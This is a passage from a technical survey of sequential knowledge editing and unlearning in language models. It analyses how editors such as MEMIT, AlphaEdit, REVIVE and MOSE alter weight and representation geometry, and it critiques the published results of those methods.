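Between 100 and 200 edits, the MEMIT figure rises by about 912. Since the size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes, those hundred updates must have averaged at least 9.1 each, more than the first ten combined, so the individual updates had grown. A likely reason is that MEMIT computes each update from the current model, and a damaged model produces unusual keys and large residuals, which lead to a larger update.

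The size of the largest singular value doesn't fully explain the damage, though. It was similar after 10 MEND edits (14.08) and 100 ROME edits (15.62), but MEND had seriously damaged general performance by about 10 edits, while the decline with ROME became noticeable only beyond about 100. This comparison is rough because the performance figures come from edits on a different dataset, the question-answering set ZsRE, and the two editors change different layers.

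The norm of the edited matrix is a simpler warning sign, and computing it needs no SVD. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tracked the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, in GPT-2 XL. It rose by 317% with ROME and by 61% with MEMIT, but by at most 0.27% in ordinary fine-tuning. The measured growth depends heavily on the choice of norm. When Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the L1 norm of one edited matrix grew about sixfold, while its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, grew about 200-fold. The growth is therefore concentrated in a small share of the entries, which the L1 norm underweights. Neither norm reliably detects rotation, since rotating a matrix leaves its L2 norm unchanged.

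### Dominant directions of the weights

Zhang and colleagues studied directions as well as size in the feed-forward matrices of LLaMA3-8B. They define a component's energy as its singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Keeping only the top components, up to 5% of the total energy, preserved about 62.6% of the model's original score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

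They then tested which directions tolerate disturbance. They sorted the singular vectors into ten groups, each holding a tenth of the energy, and added random noise to one group G at a time:

Δ = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, for j in G and every i

The αᵢⱼ are random numbers, and Δ is scaled so that ‖Δ‖ equals ε for every group. Noise in the top 20% of the energy sharply reduced performance, while noise in the bottom 30% had little effect.

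This may partly reflect which inputs the layer usually receives. For a key k, the expected squared change in the output is ε² times the average of (vⱼᵀk)² over the group. If real keys lie mostly along the dominant input directions, noise there changes the output more, regardless of what those directions do. Zhang and colleagues also added noise to groups of output directions uᵢ, across all inputs, and found a similar pattern. This comparison doesn't depend on which input directions are common, because the expected squared change in the output is the same for every group, so the extra damage must come from how later layers respond to changes in the dominant output directions.

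The sequential test applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. After each round, it measured editing success, GLUE scores and two properties of the dominant subspace of the weights, defined as the top 10% of the energy. One was the cosine similarity between low-rank reconstructions of the original and edited matrices. The other was the cosine similarity between a dominant singular vector of the edited matrix and each of the original singular vectors.

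According to their text, editing success and general performance fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. The reconstruction cosine dropped sharply only after about round 15. Individual dominant vectors turned gradually and were nearly orthogonal to the originals by round 20. (The text refers to the two similarity plots the wrong way round, so anyone checking the timing should go by the plots' captions.)

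The sharp drop in the reconstruction cosine can't have caused a decline that began about 500 edits earlier. The cosine may be slow to reflect damage. Two matrices of equal norm with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that norm, which could be enough to disrupt the later layers. The gradual rotation of individual vectors may also have done harm before the subspace moved. But the decline could have partly caused the drop, if a model that is already failing produces larger updates that overwhelm the original directions. Separating these explanations would require measuring the size of each round's update and doing several runs with different facts.

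With AlphaEdit, by contrast, the dominant singular vectors probably turned a long way before the model collapsed. Over 10,000 edits, the highest cosine similarity between a dominant vector and any of the originals fell steadily to below 0.3, while general performance held up until about 8,000 edits.

Near-orthogonality also needs careful interpretation, because a large new direction can take the top rank while the old links survive, as with the intruder dimensions found after LoRA. The earlier vector, made of equal parts of 1,600 directions, has a cosine of only 0.025 with each. If W has no singular value above 1 and a rank-one update of strength 50 uses this vector as its input direction, the leading input direction of the edited matrix will lie close to it. The layer's output does not change for any input orthogonal to this vector. But each original singular vector now produces an added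 output of size 1.25 along one fixed vector, which is larger than its original output, so the new link outweighs the old ones even though they are still there.

Something like this may have happened in the MEMIT runs. In GPT-J, the L2 norm of the edited matrix had grown 53-fold after 2,000 edits, so the original weights were tiny compared with what the edits had added. One could check by computing ‖(Wₜ − W₀)vᵢ‖/σᵢ, the ratio of added to original output, for the old dominant directions. One could also subtract the few largest components of Wₜ − W₀ and test the model again. If its abilities returned, a few oversized additions would have caused the damage, and the original structure would have survived.

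Zhang and colleagues' intervention is stronger evidence than the timing. When they filtered MEMIT's updates with REVIVE, which keeps the dominant directions fixed, the model kept its general performance. But in GPT-J the filter also limited the L2 norm to 163 after 10,000 edits, compared with 20,947 without it, so the result doesn't show whether protecting those directions helped in itself or mainly by keeping the updates small.

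### Relative change in representations

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) decompose representations instead of weights and locate the weak point at the other end of the singular value spectrum. They collected the outputs of the down-projection matrix on 100,000 prompts from web text and centred them. The resulting matrix H has one column per sample, so its left singular vectors uₖ are the principal components.

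They compare the change an edit causes along each component with the component's usual size. With n samples, the variance along uₖ is σₖ²/n, as before, so the usual size (the root mean square) is σₖ/√n. If an edit changes a representation by Δh, the change along uₖ is cₖ = uₖᵀΔh, and dividing by the usual size gives the relative change:

Rₖ = √n |cₖ|/σₖ

A shift of 0.01 gives an Rₖ of 0.001 along a component whose usual size is 10, but an Rₖ of 10 along one whose usual size is 0.001. Ren and colleagues state as a theorem that changes of equal absolute size are relatively larger where σₖ is smaller, which follows directly from the definition of Rₖ. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that edits produce much change in the minor components, or that those components matter.

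The changes that repeated edits make along a component add up. If they all have the same sign and the components stay fixed, Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the signs are random, it grows roughly with the square root of that number, so 1,000 edits would multiply it by about 32 rather than 1,000.

### Have the representations collapsed?

Ren and colleagues call the starting condition dimensional collapse, in which some directions carry almost no variance. The first four columns of the table show their evidence for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose representations have 4,096 dimensions. The last column is the largest singular value multiplied by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the approximate relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic.

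| Layer | Effective rank, share of dimensions | Largest singular value | Smallest, in millionths | 32-bit resolution, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.3% | 194 | 3.4 | 23 |
| 10 | 75.7% | 303 | 7.6 | 36 |
| 15 | 77.6% | 505 | 120 | 60 |
| 20 | 79.6% | 538 | 7.2 | 64 |
| 25 | 79.6% | 619 | 9.5 | 74 |
| 30 | 50.4% | 4,922 | 38.5 | 587 |
| 31 | 25.0% | 13,003 | 3,050 | 1,550 |

An effective rank of 75% to 80% is hard to call a collapse, because singular values spaced evenly from the largest down to zero would have an effective rank of about 82% by the entropy definition given earlier. Only the last two layers in the table look strongly compressed, and editors such as MEMIT usually change much earlier layers.

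The evidence for collapse is therefore mostly the smallest singular values and the condition numbers calculated from them, which reach 128 million. Ren and colleagues report using PyTorch's standard SVD but don't state the number format, which is 32-bit by default. If they kept that default, the smallest singular value is below 32-bit resolution in five of the seven layers and within about a factor of two of it in the other two. These values could be rounding error. Repeating the SVD in 64 bits would help, but it can't restore digits lost when the model computed the representations.

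The values of Rₖ also suggest a problem with one direction. After a single AlphaEdit edit, the average Rₖ at layer 15 was 20.9 and the largest was 81,100. The direction with the largest value accounts for about 95% of the total over all 4,096 directions, and the rest average about 1.1. A processing step could leave one direction with almost no variance. For example, subtracting the average of each vector's coordinates from that vector would remove all variance along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Comparing the last principal component with that direction would show whether this happened.

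### Signs of mismatched texts

Ren and colleagues report that a single edit often pushes Rₖ above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions, which would mean that the edit changes nearly every direction by more than its usual size. Other numbers in their tables make this doubtful. At layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the average length of Δh is the same to two decimal places for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME, rising from 1.79 to 9.00. At layer 31 it falls to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.53, respectively. Three different editors are unlikely to produce changes of the same average length at five layers, and a large change at layer 30 should not nearly vanish one layer later.

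One explanation is that many of the comparisons used different texts before and after the edit. The difference between two unrelated samples has a root mean square √2 times that of one sample, and the average absolute value of a normally distributed number is about 0.80 times its root mean square. Unrelated texts would therefore give an average Rₖ of about 1.13 in every direction, close to the 1.1 at layer 15. The averages do differ between editors in layer 31 of a DeepSeek reasoning model, where a single edit with any of the three editors raised Rₖ above 1 in only one of 4,096 directions.

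The stability of the principal components during AlphaEdit's run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also fits this explanation. Ren and colleagues compared the first 2,000 components at layer 30 with those of the unedited model. The cosine was 0.003 after the first edit, 0.940 after the second and 0.002 after the fourth. Accumulating damage would not nearly disappear after the second edit and return by the fourth, but switching between two sets of texts could produce this pattern.

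The paper describes these numbers as cosines of the smallest principal angle. That can't be right, because the cosines fall as more components are included. A larger subspace contains the smaller one, so the smallest angle can only shrink or stay the same, and its cosine can't fall. The numbers are probably cosines of the largest angle. In that case, 0.003 means that at least one of the 2,000 directions is almost missing after the edits, while the others may have hardly moved.

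The leading components are less sensitive to the choice of texts, and here there is a clear difference between editors.

| Edits | AlphaEdit, first 10 components | ROME, first 10 | AlphaEdit, first 200 | ROME, first 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.412 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.274 | 0.925 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.005 | 0.910 | 0.000 |
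| 1,000 | 0.973 | 0.012 | 0.128 | 0.001 |

At least one of the ten leading directions was largely lost between the 10th and 20th ROME edits. AlphaEdit kept all ten close to their original subspace for 1,000 edits, although the leading 200 directions had moved a long way by then. A mismatch in texts can't easily explain such a large difference. Anyone repeating the experiment should save the exact texts and run the unedited model on a second sample to see how far the directions move without any edit.

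### Does relative change predict performance?

Ren and colleagues then compared Rₖ with editing performance as the edits accumulated. They took the median Rₖ in each edited layer, averaged these medians over the layers, and computed the rank correlation between this average and each of four scores. Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answers, and generalisation measures whether it still gives them when the questions are reworded. Locality measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and portability measures whether the model can reason from the new facts. A correlation of −1 means the score always fell as Rₖ rose. WISE is an editor that stores new facts in added parameters.

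| Score | AlphaEdit | MEMIT | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.20 | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| Generalisation | 0.64 | −0.42 | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Locality | 0.03 | −0.73 | −0.91 | −0.49 |
| Portability | 0.35 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.66 |

The correlations are statistically significant for all four measures with ROME, all but generalisation with MEMIT, only reliability with WISE, and none with AlphaEdit. Using the median keeps the one extreme direction from distorting these results, but a mismatch in the texts could still distort them.

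The strong correlations between Rₖ and performance are weaker evidence than they look. The p-values imply that each editor was measured at only nine checkpoints, and both Rₖ and the damage tend to increase with the number of edits. Anything else that grows over a run, including the size of Wₜ − W₀, would probably also correlate with performance. A better test would compare many runs after the same number of edits to see whether those with a higher Rₖ performed worse.

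AlphaEdit's results don't refute the theory either. Ren and colleagues suggest that its projection keeps updates away from harmful directions. AlphaEdit's performance also held fairly steady, so there was less decline for Rₖ to predict. In another of their summaries of the data, higher Rₖ even correlated with better generalisation (0.78).

### Dominant weight directions and minor representation directions

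Zhang and colleagues find that dominant directions are the most sensitive, while Ren and colleagues find that minor ones are. Both findings can be true, because the two groups decompose different matrices and measure sensitivity differently. Zhang and colleagues decompose W and measure how much performance falls after a change of fixed absolute size. Ren and colleagues decompose the outputs of W and measure how much each component changes relative to its usual size, regardless of the effect on performance.

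In one simple case the two sets of output directions coincide. If the keys vary equally in all directions, the principal components of the outputs are the left singular vectors of W. Let W = diag(10, 0.1), and let the keys have a variance of 1 along each axis, so that the outputs usually have sizes of about 10 and 0.1. An edit that shifts both outputs by 0.1 changes the first by 1% of its usual size and the second by 100%. To a first approximation, the effect of each shift on the model's loss is

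gₖcₖ

where gₖ is how fast the loss changes along direction k. Rₖ contains cₖ but not gₖ, so a relative change of 100% may do no harm. Zhang and colleagues' output-side experiment is in effect a test of gₖ, and it suggests that gₖ is larger in the dominant directions.

Another reason to doubt that relative change matters in itself is that Ren and colleagues measure the output of one feed-forward layer, which is only one contribution to the hidden representation that later layers receive. The full representation may vary a great deal in a direction where the feed-forward output hardly varies. A change in that direction would then give a high Rₖ even though it is small compared with the normal variation in what later layers receive. Computing Rₖ from the full hidden representation would avoid this problem.

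Minor directions could still matter for knowledge that general tests miss. GLUE measures broad language skills, so a model could lose many rare facts and still score nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues' noise experiments show that general performance depends most on dominant directions, but they don't show where damage to individual facts occurs.

Restoring part of an edited model's representation would directly test where the damage lies. After several hundred edits, a researcher could run the original and edited models on the same texts and, at one edited layer, reset only the dominant components of the edited model's representation to their original values. A second run would reset only the minor components. The researcher should score both runs on general tasks and on facts that no edit was meant to change. If resetting the dominant components restored more of the performance, even when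 both resets undid the same absolute amount of change, the damage would be mainly in those components. If resetting the minor components restored more, that would support Ren and colleagues' account, which now lacks this kind of evidence.

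## Designing updates that limit geometric change

Researchers have tried to reduce the damage from repeated edits by restricting the updates in different ways. AlphaEdit protects the outputs for a sample of ordinary keys, PRUNE limits the strength of the accumulated update, REVIVE protects the dominant subspace of the weights, and MOSE keeps every singular value the same.

The two-dimensional edit from earlier shows how much the choice matters. The matrix is diag(3, 1), and the edit should change the output for the key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (1, 1). An unrelated key, (1, 0), should keep its output of (3, 0).

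| Restriction | New output for the edited key | Output for the unrelated key | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 3.18 and 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit, protecting the unrelated key | (0.5, 1) | (3, 0) | 3.05 and 0.98 |
| PRUNE | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 3.18 and 0.94 |
| REVIVE, protecting the first direction | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 and 1 |
| MOSE, ignoring the unrelated key | (0.71, 0.71) | (2.12, −2.12) | 3 and 1 |
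| MOSE, giving both keys equal weight | (0.10, 1.00) | (2.99, −0.30) | 3 and 1 |

### Projecting away from preserved keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts as the columns of a matrix K₀. They decompose K₀K₀ᵀ, discard every singular vector with an eigenvalue above 0.01, and keep the rest as the columns of Û. The projection P = ÛÛᵀ removes the parts of a key that the preserved keys use heavily. An update that acts only on what is left barely changes the preserved outputs, so AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's preservation term. Its update is

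ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K₁ and R hold the new keys and residuals, as in MEMIT, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the update.

A single edit shows what the projection costs. If r is the residual and q = Pk is the part of the key that survives, the formula reduces to

ΔW = r qᵀ/(1 + ‖q‖²)

and the output moves by a fraction ‖q‖²/(1 + ‖q‖²) of the residual. That is 90% if ‖q‖² is 9, but only 9% if it is 0.1. AlphaEdit therefore has trouble writing a fact whose key lies almost entirely in directions that the preserved keys use.

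The protection is also only approximate, because 100,000 preserved keys in a few thousand dimensions probably leave no true null space, meaning no direction orthogonal to all of them. With the cutoff of 0.01, the sum of squared output changes over the preserved keys can reach 0.01‖ΔW‖². If the norm of the accumulated update grows tenfold, this limit grows a hundredfold.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100. The edited model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. They also measured how often the model still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that no edit was meant to change. This rate, called specificity, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the model lost a good deal of knowledge about similar subjects even in the original experiment.

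In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores with 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows efficacy (how often the model preferred the new answer) and specificity for two of their models.

| Edits | LLaMA3-8B, efficacy | LLaMA3-8B, specificity | GPT-J, efficacy | GPT-J, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
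| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

Both scores compare two answers, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%. GPT-J's recovery after 5,000 edits is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real. The figures for 10,000 edits seem reliable, because the REVIVE study measured almost the same specificity for AlphaEdit on both models (52.3% and 60.8%). The drop at 5,000 edits is more doubtful. All four models in Suresh and Hariharan's study scored between 48% and 49% at that point, yet GPT-J's scores on general tasks declined only gradually.

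LLaMA3-8B also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, its score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan also found that text generated after editing was incoherent, even when they replaced a faulty text generator in the released code. They could not tell whether AlphaEdit or the remaining code was responsible.

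AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy reached only 45% after 2,000 edits. That model normalises the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden representation, which alters any change computed for that output. On Phi-3, efficacy barely changed from its starting value, but on Qwen2.5-3B it reached 99.8%.

### Limiting strengths and removing directions

PRUNE, from Ma and colleagues, works on the sum of all updates so far. It decomposes the sum and compares each singular value σ̂ with σ_max, the largest singular value of the original matrix. Values below σ_max stay the same, and larger ones become

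σ_max + log_α(σ̂/σ_max)

where α sets how strongly the method shrinks them. With natural logarithms and σ_max = 10, a value of 935 would become about 14.5. In the two-dimensional example, the update's only singular value is 1, which is below 3, so PRUNE changes nothing.

PRUNE limits the singular values of the accumulated update but keeps its singular vectors. A direction whose singular value shrinks from 935 to 14.5 is still stronger than any in the original matrix, so it can still rank first. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues apply the limit only once, after the last edit, so the editor computes every update from an unrestrained model.

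On LLaMA-2 7B, PRUNE's limit on the update kept performance on general tasks close to the original after 100 MEMIT edits from ZsRE, whereas performance fell nearly to zero with plain MEMIT. The limit extended MEND's useful range only from about 10 edits to 20. On ConceptEdit, a benchmark that changes the definitions of concepts, PRUNE slowed the loss of edited knowledge but didn't stop it. With PRUNE, the model gave the new answer in 76% of cases after 20 ROME edits and in 36% after 200, compared with 10% after 200 edits without PRUNE.

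REVIVE removes directions instead. Zhang and colleagues take the k leading singular vectors that hold a share τ of the energy, usually 10%. They then remove every part of the update that reads from the dominant input directions or writes to the dominant output directions:

ΔW_safe = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) ΔW (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

This sets the first k rows and the first k columns of P = UᵀΔWV to zero (P is the matrix from earlier, not AlphaEdit's projection). For each protected direction, W′vᵢ = σᵢuᵢ and W′ᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ still hold, so W′ keeps the old singular vectors and their singular value. Zhang and colleagues report that dominant singular vectors stayed perfectly aligned throughout a run with REVIVE. The formula guarantees this after each update, so the alignment confirms that the filter works but isn't separate evidence that it protects the model's abilities.

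The filter can also delete the edit itself. In the two-dimensional example, the new fact needs a link to the dominant output direction, so REVIVE removes the whole update. Real edits spread over many directions, and later layers can often use what the filter leaves. Raising the threshold τ from 5% to 30% in LLaMA3-8B increased specificity after 10,000 MEMIT edits from 59.7% to 71.9%, but reduced the share of reworded prompts on which the model preferred the new answer from 86.0% to 67.6%.

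Zhang and colleagues tested several editors on the same model with the same 10,000 CounterFact edits, in batches of 100, so the editors' results can be compared directly.

| LLaMA3-8B after 10,000 edits | New answer preferred on reworded prompts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.4% | 89.7% |
| MEMIT | 55.0% | 48.1% |
| PRUNE | 55.7% | 48.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9% | 52.3% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6% | 62.2% |
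| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1% | 60.2% |

REVIVE improved both scores and added only about 2% to MEMIT's running time. Models with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their original performance on general tasks. Specificity still fell by more than 27 points, and after 20,000 edits it was below 58% for both combinations in the table.

A second comparison suggests that protecting dominant directions does little to preserve neighboring facts when the editor is already stable. After 3,000 single CounterFact edits to the same model, AlphaEdit's specificity was 64.4% both with and without REVIVE. DeltaEdit, which keeps each new update at right angles to earlier ones, reached 78.7%. Interference between edits may therefore harm neighboring facts more than damage to the dominant subspace does, at least over 3,000 edits.

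### Keeping every singular value the same

MOSE multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, write the edited matrix as W′ = RW, where RᵀR = I, and choose R to minimise

λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²

The first term keeps the outputs for the preserved keys in place, and the second moves the outputs for the new keys towards their targets V₁. To solve this, they put both sets of old outputs side by side in one matrix and both sets of desired outputs in another:

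A = [√λ WK₀, WK₁], B = [√λ WK₀, V₁]

The task is now to minimise ‖RA − B‖², which is the orthogonal Procrustes problem from earlier with the rotation on the left. If BAᵀ has the SVD MSNᵀ, the answer is R = MNᵀ.

The effect on W follows from its own decomposition. Since W = UΣVᵀ,

W′ = (RU)ΣVᵀ

Multiplying a weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix R, so that W′ = RW, keeps the singular values and input directions the same and rotates every output direction. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so the condition number, effective rank and norm stay the same however many edits follow. The total change, ‖W′ − W‖, also can't exceed 2‖W‖, whereas MEMIT has no such limit.

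An edit can preserve a weight matrix's singular values and still change the model's behavior. Xu and colleagues repeatedly multiplied a weight matrix by random orthogonal matrices and found that its norm and condition number stayed stable, which they present as support for orthogonal editing. The algebra guarantees this result for any orthogonal matrix. But a random rotation in thousands of dimensions turns almost every output nearly perpendicular to its original direction. The typical error is about 1.4 times the output's length, so the layer would be useless even though its singular values were unchanged.

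The two-dimensional example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. When MOSE ignores the unrelated key, it turns all outputs clockwise by 45°. This gives the edited key the right direction but moves the unrelated output by 2.3, although that key is at right angles to the edited one. The basic rank-one edit leaves the unrelated output alone. Giving weight λ to the unrelated key reduces the turn to an angle θ with

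tan θ = 1/(1 + 9λ)

At λ = 1, the angle is 5.7°. The unrelated output now moves by only 0.3, but the edit covers just a tenth of the distance to its target.

A real layer has more dimensions, so R can turn one plane and leave the other directions alone. If it turns a plane by θ, the output for an input x moves by 2 sin(θ/2) times the length of the part of Wx in that plane. The side effects of a rotation therefore depend on how much outputs overlap, while those of an additive edit depend on how much keys overlap. A random output in a space of 4,096 dimensions has only about 2% of its length in any one plane, so a single edit would hardly move it, but many edits could. If each of 4,000 edits turned a random plane by 30°, a typical output would end up about two thirds of its own length from where it began. MOSE's preservation term should reduce this drift by an amount that depends on λ and the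 preserved keys.

Rotation also limits which facts MOSE can write. RWk always has the same length as Wk, so a longer or shorter target is out of reach. The distance between any two outputs stays fixed as well:

‖RWk₁ − RWk₂‖ = ‖Wk₁ − Wk₂‖

Suppose a layer gives nearly the same output for two buildings in Seattle, and an editor wants the model to place one in Paris and the other in Rome. No orthogonal matrix, or sequence of them, however long, can separate the two outputs at that layer.

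Despite these limits, MOSE performed well in Xu and colleagues' experiments. After 4,000 single CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, the model gave the new answer 98.9% of the time with MOSE, compared with 90.2% with AlphaEdit and 78.9% with PRUNE. Locality was 89.7% with MOSE, 78.3% with AlphaEdit and 57.6% with PRUNE. On ConceptEdit, MOSE's locality was only 68.6%. Across models, MOSE preserved 95.7% of performance on general tasks. An edit took 18.6 seconds on average, about as long as with AlphaEdit.

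The rotation may not account for all of this advantage, because MOSE also chooses which layers to change. For each edit, it picks a layer based partly on how strongly the layer responds to the fact, then changes that layer and its two neighbors. When Xu and colleagues edited a fixed layer instead, performance was clearly worse. Giving AlphaEdit the same choice of layers would show how much the rotation contributes.

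They also compared representations before and after many edits and found that MOSE changed them little. The comparison used two-dimensional plots and included only one other editor, RECT, which had already lost over 40% of its edits in the 4,000-edit test. A more informative check would be to run a large sample of ordinary text through the edited layer and report ‖RWx − Wx‖/‖Wx‖, the relative change in each output.

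One setting allows a rough comparison between MOSE and REVIVE. Both studies made 10,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100 and counted how often the model gave the new answer. The score was 94.2% with MOSE and 93.4% with AlphaEdit and REVIVE together. AlphaEdit alone scored 84.5% in the MOSE study and 90.6% in the REVIVE study, and this 6.1-point difference between studies is larger than the 0.8-point difference between the two methods.

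### Changing the key and the target

SUIT leaves AlphaEdit's formula alone and changes what goes into it. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, collect the keys of 10,000 subjects and find their leading singular vectors U_c, which represent what most subjects have in common. They then subtract that part from the key:

k′ = k − U_cU_cᵀk

The aim is the same as with ROME's C⁻¹k, but SUIT removes the shared directions entirely.

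SUIT also restricts the target. It searches for two directions of length one, w₁ to raise the probability of the new answer and w₂ to lower that of the old one, and swaps how strongly the hidden representation h points along them. The formula for the shift simplifies to

δ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

SUIT uses a penalty to encourage w₁ and w₂ to be at right angles. When they are, h + δ is a reflection of h and has the same length. MOSE's orthogonal matrix also preserves length, but MOSE applies it to every output of the layer, while SUIT uses the reflection only to set the target for the edited subject.

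Park and colleagues measured specificity more strictly than the studies above. They tested only facts that the unedited model knew, and required the correct answer to remain the model's top choice. On CounterFact, SUIT raised this score from AlphaEdit's 31.0% to 74.2% in LLaMA3-8B, and from 43.4% to 74.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, however, SUIT lowered the success rate on reworded prompts from 91.6% to 86.8% on CounterFact and from 86.3% to 76.9% on ZsRE. A narrower key seems to protect neighboring facts partly by making the edit less likely to apply to reworded prompts.

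### Normalizing edits over a long sequence

A different approach doesn't protect any part of the original matrix. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, study editors that adjust each edit using statistics from all the edits so far, which they call lifelong normalization. For every new fact, these editors compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which shows how the output should move. They then subtract the running mean μ and divide by the running spread. StableEdit, the editor that the paper proposes, also removes correlations between coordinates, using the running covariance matrix S:

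g̃ = S^(−1/2)(g − μ)

The weight update comes from a least-squares fit to these normalized gradients, with a penalty on its size.

Subtracting the mean matters because a shared component would accumulate. If n updates each contain the same part m plus an unrelated part of typical size s, the expected squared size of their sum is

n²‖m‖² + ns²

Without m, the sum of n updates grows with the square root of n. For 20,000 edits in batches of 100, n is 200, so the accumulated update is about 14 times the size of one update instead of up to 200 times. In the paper's measurements, consecutive updates were close to orthogonal with normalization, while AlphaEdit's updates kept growing.

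The paper also describes a self-reinforcing loop in which accurate statistics produce limited updates, and limited updates keep the statistics accurate. But the proof assumes that the true gradient statistics change less and less over time, which limited updates alone don't imply. Ma and colleagues support this assumption by showing that their running estimates stabilize. However, a running average gives each new batch less weight than the last, so it would stabilize even if the true average kept changing.

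In the ablation, removing normalization from StableEdit left Mistral-7B essentially unedited, probably because the raw gradients were too small to change much. After 20,000 edits on the WikiBigEdit benchmark, the share of correct new answers was 78.9% with StableEdit, but 39.1% both without normalization and in the unedited model. The other scores without normalization were almost as close to the unedited model's. A control that scaled the raw gradients up to the size of the normalized ones would show whether centring and whitening do more than set the size of the update.

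Even so, StableEdit performs well after many edits. After 20,000 ZsRE edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 90.6% of the time with StableEdit and 86.1% with AlphaEdit. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it did so 97.9% of the time with StableEdit and 6.4% with AlphaEdit. StableEdit also took 0.1 seconds per edit, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits, StableEdit scored 72.4%.

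Reasoning improved much less than recall. In the Mistral run, StableEdit scored 37.2% on questions that require combining several facts, up from about 30% without effective editing. A stable editor can therefore store most new facts without making them available for reasoning.

### Unlearning updates with the same constraints

ReGLU and null-space LoRA unlearning apply a similar idea to unlearning by protecting directions that the retain set uses. LoRA writes its update as a product BA of two narrow matrices. If P projects away from the retain-set keys K_r, the update

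ΔW = BAP

satisfies ΔW K_r = 0 whatever values training gives A and B. Even gradient ascent could not change that layer's outputs for those keys.

The same projection limits how much the model can forget. Split a forget-set key k into Pk, the part that training can act on, and the rest. The new output is

W′k = W(k − Pk) + (W + BA)Pk

and the first term is exactly what it was before unlearning. If 90% of the key's squared length lies in retain-set directions, Pk has only about a third of the length of k. Changing the output by a given amount then takes an update about three times as large. Knowledge that the forget set shares with the retain set is therefore the hardest to remove, and a good retain score may partly reflect incomplete forgetting.

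Protection can also constrain the update's outputs. If the columns of Q span the retain set's outputs, the update (I − QQᵀ)BA can't add anything in that subspace. But retain-set keys can still produce changes in other directions, which later layers may use. Only the input-side constraint guarantees that the layer's retain-set outputs stay the same.

SEMU uses SVD to choose the directions that unlearning may change. With r chosen output directions in U_r and r input directions in V_r, such an update has the form

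ΔW = U_r T V_rᵀ

where T is a small r × r matrix. For r = 10, training adjusts only 100 numbers, however large W is. Small updates are not necessarily selective, however. The retain-set outputs stay fixed for every possible T only if the directions in V_r are at right angles to the retain-set keys. The choice of directions may also affect how easily the knowledge returns, which is why some methods aim at minor components.

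Rotation control unlearning handles successive deletion requests by treating the change for each one as a rotation. Two rotations in planes at right angles to each other don't interfere, and their order makes no difference. If the planes overlap, the second rotation moves some of what the first moved and can partly undo it. Keeping the planes at right angles prevents this, but a space of d dimensions has room for at most d/2 such planes. With 4,096 dimensions, that allows at most 2,048 requests if each needs one plane, and fewer if each needs several.

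## Judging whether unlearning removed the knowledge

Limits on an update can protect other knowledge, but they don't show whether the update removed the target knowledge or only hid it. To find out, a researcher can check the model's outputs, then its hidden representations, and then whether the answers come back after relearning.

### Checking outputs

Checking one answer per question is a weak test of unlearning, because the correct answer may still be the second most likely. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, scored how much a model's answers to TOFU questions revealed the true facts. With a single answer per question, NPO lowered the score from 26.7 to 18.6. With 64 sampled answers per question, the score was 84.3 before unlearning, still 75.9 after NPO, and higher, at 96.7, after RMU.

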